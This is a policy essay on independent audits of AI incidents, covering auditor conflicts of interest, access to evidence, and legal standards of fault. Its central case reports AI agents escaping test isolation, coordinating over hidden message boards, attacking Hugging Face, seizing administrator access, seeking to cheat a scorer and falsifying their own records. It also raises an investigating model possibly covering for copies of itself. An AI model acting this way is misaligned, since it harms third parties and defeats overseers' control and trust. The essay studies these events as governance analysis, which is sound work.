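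The old system already had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. These safeguards didn't prevent the false passes. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

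It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI incidents. The colleges could catch a false reading because the amount of sulfur dioxide in a chimney can be measured. Nobody can measure reasonable care that way, so two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer took it, and a lenient auditor can always call the leniency a matter of judgment. Re-checks would work better on the factual parts of a finding, such as whether the developer ran the tests it says it ran, or when it first noticed the incident.

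Research on credit ratings is consistent with the Gujarat results. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Results from a companion experiment in Gujarat were less encouraging for the alternative of government inspection. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and the same co-authors tested more frequent inspections by the regulator's own staff. The extra visits barely changed average pollution, partly because the regulator had already been sending inspectors to the plants it most suspected. Even when inspectors have no financial tie to the plants, their effect depends on which plants they visit.

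### How firms pick arbitrators

Paying auditors centrally may not help much if one side can still influence who gets the job. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) showed this using about 9,000 American disputes between investors and brokerage firms. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs these arbitrations and pays the arbitrators. A computer randomly selects a list of candidates, and each side strikes out names and ranks the rest.

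A brokerage firm goes through the arbitrator selection process repeatedly and learns how arbitrators tend to rule, while most customers go through it once. Egan, Matvos and Seru used past awards to identify which arbitrators leaned toward the industry and which toward consumers. The industry-friendly ones were about 40% more likely to be selected. Since the lists of candidates were random, the difference had to come from how the parties struck and ranked the names.

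The study also includes a model in which arbitrators compete to be chosen. All of them, including those who started out neutral, drift toward favoring the industry, and consumers would do better if both sides had less say in the selection. The model predicts this drift because the better-informed side in effect does most of the choosing, but the study did not observe it directly.

This suggests that in AI cases, requiring both sides to agree on an auditor to decide fault could favor the developer, even though it sounds fair. The defrauded retiree would know nothing about the candidates, while the developer's lawyers would know every finding the candidates had made. Publishing those findings would help her somewhat, but drawing the auditor at random would help her more.

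### Remedies proposed for AI

AI evaluators have proposed some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, including on serious incidents. Under its conditions, AI companies wouldn't own or govern the evaluators' organizations or do other significant business with them, and no payment would depend on what an evaluator finds.

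That last condition is necessary, but it doesn't change the future fees in the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access to models, depends on a favorable report. METR and similar groups rely on developers' goodwill for access even when they take no fee. The paper says that letting companies choose their own auditors "has created recurring problems in other industries". Ball's own plan lets developers choose their auditors. He is one of the paper's many listed authors, but being listed doesn't mean that he endorses every claim in it.

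ARI has the most complete set of rules. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the auditors. This would stop a developer from withholding payment over a bad report or negotiating a price for a favorable one. The developer could still pick a lenient auditor, so ARI would also require at least one examination by someone the developer didn't pick. When private auditors first join the government's examiners, the developer would be examined by both the government and a private auditor of its choice. In the final phase, the developer would still pick one private auditor, but the government would assign a second to replace its own examiners.

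*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls for a federal body that accredits auditors, collects fees from the industry and assigns audits neutrally. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors. The fee scheme is opt-in, though, so a developer that does not want a neutral auditor could presumably stay out.

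Auditors assigned by the government depend on officials for work, so they may want to please those officials, who might have a favorite company or a grudge. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. A random draw among qualified auditors, the method tested in the Gujarat experiment, would avoid most of this problem.

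Insurers could also pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues like the idea because an insurer wants to know the true risk before it sells a policy. They admit that there is little evidence on any alternative to having the audited company pay, and they don't recommend a particular one. The argument seems right for audits done before an incident, but it fails afterward. A liability insurer pays out when its customer is at fault, so it would save money if the auditor found the incident excusable, which gives it much the same interest as the developer.

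#### Revenue caps and rotation

ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer, but doesn't name a figure. Brundage and colleagues say the usual benchmark in other fields is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and suspect that frontier AI may need a higher one. A 15% cap would be hard to meet with developers alone, because an auditor would need at least seven of similar size and ARI's plan covers only "a handful". An auditor could also take on other kinds of client to meet the cap.

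A cap might not have prevented the audit failure at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, well under 1% of the roughly $9 billion Andersen took in worldwide that year. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. The scandal destroyed Andersen, which suggests that even the risk of an enormous loss to a firm may not restrain the individuals who make the decisions. One remedy is to have the lead auditor sign the report by name. Brundage and colleagues cite research that found this improved financial audits.

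ARI also wants government teams and private auditors to rotate periodically. Rotation limits the fees an auditor can expect from any one client, but a reputation for leniency can still attract the next client. Gujarat's old system had rotation and still had this problem. Government assignment would deal with it, so rotation makes more sense as an addition to assignment than as a substitute. Rotation also has a drawback, because each departing auditor takes its knowledge of the developer's systems with it.

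#### Job moves and private ties

A developer can reward an individual auditor with a job offer, even if it pays the auditor's employer nothing. ARI would restrict moves between developers and the people who examine them, including government examiners. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who used to work at the company he is evaluating, and whose sister still works there and holds the shares he gave up when he left. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity.

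Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't prevent a company from using future access as leverage and doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Donors matter because philanthropy funds much of this work. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced staff and funding ties between evaluation groups, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism. One example is Page Hedley, who heads the evaluation group Guidelight and used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor.

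The ties are real, but they don't always show which side someone favors. In 2025, for example, Hedley helped organize a public campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. A pending job offer is much more worrying than an old job because the company can still withdraw the offer. An auditor with other work is also safer than one without it. In a comment on the post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

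#### Liability and loss of accreditation

Other remedies increase the penalties auditors face if their failures are caught. Under ARI's plan, a marked disagreement between two examinations would prompt a review, and an auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its government accreditation. ARI would also eventually allow lawsuits against auditors for carelessness, while the FRONTIER Act would rule them out after a catastrophe.

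Damages and loss of accreditation are both limited as threats to an auditor. A small nonprofit can't pay $40 million in damages, so a judgment larger than its assets and insurance gives it no further reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer might watch the auditor's work more closely than a regulator does. Withdrawing accreditation works even if the auditor has no money, but a regulator with only three accredited auditors will be reluctant to lose one. The threat is credible only when enough other auditors can take over the work.

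### New York City's hiring-tool law

The audited company may also control whether an audit happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends much of this discretion. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers know their systems best, but they could also use that knowledge to avoid audits at times and depths that would embarrass them.

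New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of the AI hiring tools it covers. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer decides whether its tool falls under the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 with posted audits and 13 with the required notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may have concluded that the law doesn't apply to it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own staff found at least 17 potential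 violations at the same companies.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cites this law in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) as an example of an audit rule that seems too narrow to change what employers do. It warns that badly designed audits can miss the most important sources of risk and the harms that most affect people, or can "do more to protect AI companies than people". The last of these seems the greatest danger when an audit has legal force. A developer that chose the timing and scope of its audit could defend itself in a lawsuit with a favorable report that didn't cover the issue in dispute. A legislature could prevent that by requiring an audit after every serious incident and letting the auditor decide its scope.

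### Are there enough independent auditors?

Strict rules on independence may leave too few people to do the audits. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organizations specializing in outside assessment of frontier AI had only a few hundred employees doing that work full-time. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Many other experts hold shares in AI companies, and former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly. A rule against hiring anyone with recent industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how a frontier lab works.

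Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that small organizations also depend more on each client. So the shortage of evaluators makes conflicts of interest more likely and rules against them more expensive. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for the shortage by requiring companies that sign to get independent outside evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators.

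Independence is also of little use without skill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had no commercial stake in the facial recognition systems it tested. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that for years it still failed to measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this after outside researchers exposed the problem, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

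Money can ease the shortage over time. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes the field as "dramatically under-resourced", though Fathom promotes private verification. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European technology think tank, calls for public grants and competitions to increase the supply of assessors, and for accreditation by the EU's AI Office. The Gujarat experiment is a little encouraging, because more auditors volunteered for its strict new rules than it had room for. The new rules also paid nearly twice as much. But Gujarat already had dozens of certified audit firms, and random assignment does little when the regulator has only two or three auditors to choose from.

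Conflict-of-interest rules can be stricter for some roles than for others. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors if their ties were disclosed. This division would suit rulings on excuse particularly well. Few people have the skill to examine a frontier model, but courts routinely ask non-specialists, with help from experts, to judge whether a company behaved reasonably. People with no stake in the industry could make that judgment while experts with conflicts of interest helped to establish the facts. The risk is that a decider who can't follow the evidence will adopt the experts' conclusion, including any bias that comes from their conflicts.

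## What evidence the auditor can see

Even a skilled auditor with no conflicts of interest can judge only the evidence it sees, and a private auditor usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation of that attack is the most detailed example so far. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to an unusual amount of raw material, but it also decided which period they could study and what they could publish.

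### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a program using one specified vulnerability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages and that roughly 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

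Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of its programs in the specified way. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answers, and most of the attackers were looking for information about that scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

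Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible.

### The terms of the investigation

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, although the original plan was for two.

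On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehavior. That is a fair question, but an answer of yes would also help OpenAI, because other people designed the benchmark.

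OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. This left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as what happened inside OpenAI after the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* recounts that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between July 13 and 19. The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident and what it planned to change.

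OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though it had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general terms of their work. The investigators state at the start of the report that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One of those cuts concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also let the report quote at most 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning word for word, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100.

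METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyze the material. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, each recording an agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 others and the full contents of the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. They then tried to trace a sample of messages to the agents that had written them. Most of those agents weren't in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back for a third visit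 with about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen.

This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the set. Many transcripts still had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

On the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra material that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report published after the second visit would have missed this. The investigators found clear signs of falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

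OpenAI deserves credit for confirming a weakness in its own data and then supplying most of what was missing, but the investigators couldn't have forced it to. When they proposed a broader set of data on August 3, OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. In a lawsuit, the other side could have asked a judge to order OpenAI to produce the data.

### Facts without a finding of fault

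The report establishes a great deal about what the agents did, but it doesn't determine whether OpenAI was careless, which wasn't one of the seven questions.

Some of the facts would matter in a negligence suit, though. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. On July 7 it approved a restart. By the next day agents were again using the repository to exchange messages. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

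A lawyer for Hugging Face would argue that OpenAI had plenty of warning. OpenAI's lawyer might answer that the company found a flaw, dealt with it before resuming, and told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, though it is hard to measure hacking ability with them on.

To choose between these arguments, someone would need to know who approved the restart, what they knew about the message boards, and which precautions they considered. The terms of the investigation excluded nearly all of this. Parts of the chronology also rest on OpenAI's word, including its statement that the July 6 switch erased all the earlier messages.

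### Was it independent?

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They praise OpenAI for bringing them in during its own investigation and for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

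Critics argue that the terms ruled out independence, because a company has too much control over a report if it can cut the text, choose the period and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They say that calling the result independent mainly gives the company good publicity. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had said in the Guardian that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

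The critics are right about the terms, but the terms probably damaged some kinds of finding more than others. The investigators had little reason to distort the number of agents or the order of events, and Hugging Face's own published timeline made that harder to do. The terms would matter much more for a judgment about whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests. A company would push hardest to soften words like "careless", and OpenAI's comments did lead the investigators to change some of the report's emphasis and tone.

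### When AI models do the investigating

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, which they spot-checked as best they could. They warn that relying on the model this much could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, 2026).

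Some of the problems were ordinary errors. GPT-5.6 Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. Some results also depended heavily on the definition the model applied. It found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their records, but earlier, looser searches had put the figure at around 50%.

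GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, that copy wrote that the first summary might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the action.

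Most awkwardly, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Nobody knows how far a model will go to cover for copies of itself, and an opposing lawyer would raise this at once.

An auditor could fix some of this by repeating the analysis with another developer's model, or with an open model run on OpenAI's own computers, and comparing the results. It could also plant known examples of misconduct in the data and count how many the model finds. It couldn't read everything by hand, since Wijk and colleagues say that without AI a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Until auditors do such checks routinely, a finding based on messages a person has read deserves more weight than a percentage a model produced.

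### How much access is enough

In late July, before the investigation began, METR published a list of what outside researchers would need after a serious incident. The Decoder summarizes it. The researchers got some of these things from OpenAI but not others:

| What METR asks for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
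| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the agreed dates |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None; the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like to see what happens when developers remove parts of the training data. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, is closer to that length than its six days at OpenAI.

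METR had better access to OpenAI's models before the incident. OpenAI and three other developers let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious reason to restrict access to the research model after what the model did. But OpenAI says it encrypted the model and doesn't say it deleted it, so a court or agency might still be able to order access.

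METR's list is mostly about why a model misbehaved. Deciding whether the incident was excusable also requires evidence about the company's choices, which Brundage and colleagues cover more fully. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their rough guesses from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can still miss |
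|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Ability to test the model from outside, limited internal information, company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and past incidents, broader staff interviews | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment |
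| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and staff, continuous monitoring, safety-related internal messages | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

The OpenAI investigation doesn't fit this scale neatly. It was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but the investigators saw the kind of raw logs associated with AAL-2. They saw few records of how OpenAI made its decisions, because they weren't investigating that.

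AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to detect negligence, so it looks like the minimum for a finding meant to carry weight in a lawsuit. Even at that level, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. This may be reasonable in a routine audit, but it is much less reasonable after a disaster, when the company could owe enormous damages. AAL-3 would remove most of this assumption, but Brundage and colleagues thought it might become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest, and only with significant investment.

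Neither courts nor private auditors can reliably detect deception. Courts rely more on deterrence, since an executive who lies under oath or destroys evidence can go to prison. An executive who misleads a private auditor may risk little more than a breach-of-contract claim, unless a statute adds a penalty.

### Investigating AI incidents like air crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides for itself what to investigate, without waiting for an invitation. It can take custody of wreckage, inspect records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. It publishes its own conclusions.

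The board needs people who know the aircraft, so it usually makes the airline and the manufacturer "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers help gather facts under the board's direction, but lawyers and insurers can't represent them. The companies can propose findings, but the board does its own analysis and decides the probable cause without them.

The board can also limit what a company learns. In January 2024 a door panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. That June, after Boeing gave reporters details that weren't public, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled access to the information when it was under investigation.

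Legal powers have limits too. A manufacturer facing lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators toward someone else's mistake, even when its engineers are honest. Investigators also can't subpoena a record that never existed. Boeing had no paperwork on the removal of the door panel at its factory, apparently because nobody had created any.

The law bars only the board's own report, including its conclusion about the cause, from suits for damages. Lawyers can still use the factual reports that the board's investigators write, and the investigators can testify about facts they observed but can't give opinions on the cause. A victim's family therefore gets much of the evidence but has to prove fault separately.

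Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for AI. As Common Dreams describes their proposal, a federal agency could compel documents and testimony after a serious incident and bring in outside experts such as METR. Clear triggers would limit when it could open an investigation, and a statute would protect some confidential information. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise for this.

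Such an agency would fix the main weakness of the OpenAI investigation, because the company could no longer set the dates or the questions. It would also need to act quickly, because agents can alter records before investigators copy them. By July 19, agents had gained control of a system on which the main message board's software ran. OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, so the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had altered some messages. A duty to preserve records within hours would help, and a tribunal could later hold missing records against a developer that had ignored that duty.

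### Candor and blame

People say less to an investigator who will also decide whether to blame them. Suppose an engineer approved a risky test. Explaining her reasoning may help prevent the next accident, but if it could also cost her employer $500 million or get her fired, she will want to see a lawyer first, and the lawyer will tell her to say as little as possible.

Aviation regulators try to reduce this problem by protecting people who report violations. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within 10 days. The system has received more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many people would have reported without the protection, but it surely gave them a good reason to. During the door-panel investigation,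 the NTSB's chair told senators that the focus on naming individual Boeing workers might discourage others from talking.

There is less evidence about AI companies. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but mostly asked them about the agents. The same researchers might have been much more guarded if asked who approved the restart. OpenAI might also have hesitated over the third visit if the extra transcripts could have led to a finding that it was at fault.

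Witnesses are guarded when an investigation will assign blame. The NTSB encourages people to talk by leaving liability to others. Courts do assign blame, but they can order witnesses to answer and let the other side's lawyer question them. A private auditor that decided whether an incident was excusable but couldn't compel testimony would have to rely on guarded answers.

The natural remedy is to have one body find out what happened and another decide who was to blame. This costs more, because the second body has to repeat some of the work. It can also leave an injured person without the best analysis of her own case. The NTSB's compromise, which lets courts use the facts but not the conclusions, would be harder to apply to AI, because when GPT-5.6 Sol labels a transcript "deceptive", the label is partly a fact and partly an opinion. A law could instead protect what employees say in interviews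 and leave logs, emails and decision records open to a court. Those documents would exist even without the interviews, so the protection would take nothing away from the injured person.

### When identical records hide different causes

Fear of blame doesn't affect a log, but even complete and genuine records may not be enough on their own for an auditor to decide fault. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) studied groups of AI agents and robots whose combined actions cause harm. They built pairs of simulated accidents that had identical records but different causes.

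Suppose two AI agents each order a robot arm to move, and either order is enough to injure a worker. Both orders might take effect, or a safety lock might stop the second before it reaches the arm. A log that contains only the orders looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one.

Du and Chen measure each agent's causal responsibility for the harm with a formula from earlier work on causation:

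responsibility = 1 / (number of orders in the cause + number of other events held fixed)

The "cause" is the smallest set of orders whose removal would have prevented the harm. Sometimes this test works only if certain other events are kept as they actually happened, and the formula counts those events too. When both orders took effect, removing only one would not have prevented the harm, so the cause contains both and each agent scores 1/2. When the lock stopped the second order, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

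Du and Chen's system, Audita, tells the two versions apart because it also uses evidence of whether each order had its intended effect. It then reruns the incident without the suspected cause to check that the harm disappears. Audita gave the correct answer in every simulated accident of this kind, but Du and Chen designed both the accidents and the method, and they haven't tested it on physical robots, so the result is weaker than a perfect score suggests. Whatever the scores, no method can tell the two versions apart if its evidence is the same for both.

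Audita also depends on conditions that the Hugging Face incident didn't meet. An auditor can rerun an incident only if it can run the models, and the main model was inaccessible. Agents must also communicate through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the communication outside that channel, Audita could no longer detect some of the responsibility, although it still didn't blame anyone wrongly. OpenAI's agents used several channels, and the investigators had the full contents of only the main one.

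Du and Chen also tested AI models as judges. They gave the models accidents for which no one was responsible and offered "NONE" as an answer, but the models named a culprit every time. The main model in the study was Qwen2.5-72B, which dates from 2024, so today's models may do better. The investigators saw the opposite error, leniency, in GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that an auditor who uses an AI judge should test for both.

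They also prove a result about honest mistakes. Suppose an auditor judges each agent only by the orders it received, its actions and its duties. If an agent can follow every duty and still make a harmful mistake, no such standard can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose mistake caused harm, because an agent that made an honest mistake belongs to both groups. To catch it, the auditor would have to know the right answer to the agent's task, which the record may not contain.

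The verdict also depends on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct in their simulated accidents but kept the causes the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70% of the accidents. Two auditors with the same complete evidence could therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about who was to blame.

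## What counts as an excuse

Someone has to choose a standard of conduct before anyone can decide whether to excuse a developer. Current laws and proposals contain at least five standards, which can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts.

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in an environment that should have no connection to the internet. The agent finds a way out, gets into the control system of a cold-storage warehouse and turns off the refrigeration, which spoils $2 million of food. A stricter network barrier, costing $150,000, would have stopped it. The developer did everything its safety framework promised, which didn't include such a barrier. Two of six comparable developers use one. Nobody at the company had seen an agent escape before.

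| Test | What excuses the developer | Verdict if the prior risk was 5% | Verdict if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own framework | It kept its published promises | Excused | Excused |
| Industry custom | It did what similar companies do | Excused | Excused |
| Reasonable care | The missing precaution wasn't worth its cost | Excused | Not excused |
| Gross negligence | It didn't depart from reasonable care in an extreme way | Excused | Excused |
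| Strict liability | No amount of care | Not excused | Not excused |

The "prior risk" is the chance, judged before the test, that an agent would escape and do this damage.

### Promises and custom

The easiest of these things to check is whether a developer kept to its own safety framework, and California already bases penalties on this under SB 53. The weakness of this test is that developers write the promises themselves. ARI points out that they can now revise their safety commitments at will, so a company that expects trouble can promise less. The test can also punish developers for making ambitious promises. If the developer had promised the barrier and then failed to install it, the same accident would have put it in breach.

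If auditors judge by industry custom, at least no single company sets the standard. Most comparable developers don't have the barrier, so an auditor who looked only at custom would excuse this developer for lacking it. American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive, and they usually cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Virginia to New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a weather forecast broadcast that morning. The evening forecast was worse, but neither the *Montrose* nor the *Hooper* received it. The only radios on board were the masters' own, and they didn't work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter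 if he had heard such a report. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs responsible for lacking proper radios (Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*). Most owners didn't supply them, but Hand did not accept that as an excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the T.J. Hooper case to AI. It argues that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, can already influence a negligence suit, because courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice. It describes going without a radio as common practice at the time, but the ruling was a little narrower. In the passage excerpted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" about radios. One company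 supplied them and the rest left it to their crews. Since some had thought radios necessary, he was willing to call the others "too slack".

That makes the case more useful for AI, where safety practices differ from one company to the next. By Hand's reasoning, the fact that two developers bought the barrier is evidence against the one that didn't. It isn't conclusive, because two cautious companies can both buy a safeguard that isn't worth its price. Hand also relied on the fact that a good radio was cheap and reliable.

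Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that legislatures consider a much tougher version of this rule. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe that it could plausibly have avoided with a concrete precaution, and at least one comparable developer was using that precaution, the law could impose extra damages and make the company's directors personally liable. One company could therefore raise the standard for the whole industry by adopting a precaution.

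### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller had made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. It sank with its cargo of flour. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

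B < P × L

In the warehouse case, a 5% risk of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000. That is less than the $150,000 cost of the barrier, so the developer acted reasonably in doing without it. If the risk were above 7.5%, the expected loss would exceed the cost of the barrier and the developer would be negligent. At a 10% risk, for example, the expected loss is $200,000.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. An auditor who tried to would have to make several choices that could decide the case:

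- How much the precaution helps. P is really the amount by which the precaution lowers the risk. A barrier that reduced the risk from 10% to 4% would save only $120,000 on average, and the developer would be excused.
- Which loss to count. The $2 million is what happened to go wrong, but an escaped agent might have done far more damage or none. If the typical loss from an escape was $5 million, even a 5% risk would justify the barrier.
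- How long the precaution lasts. If each test carries a 1% risk, a barrier for one test prevents an expected loss of only $20,000. If the same barrier protects ten tests, it prevents about $200,000.

Even when the numbers are settled, people disagree about whether this is what "reasonable" means. Some legal philosophers, following Kant, hold that it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people without their consent, however expensive the precaution. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), tested which view ordinary people share. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read simple negligence cases that stated the burden, the probability and the loss. They blamed defendants more when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula predicts. But they also blamed defendants more as the risk rose, especially as the probability rose, whether or not the precaution was worth its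 cost. They did so even when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

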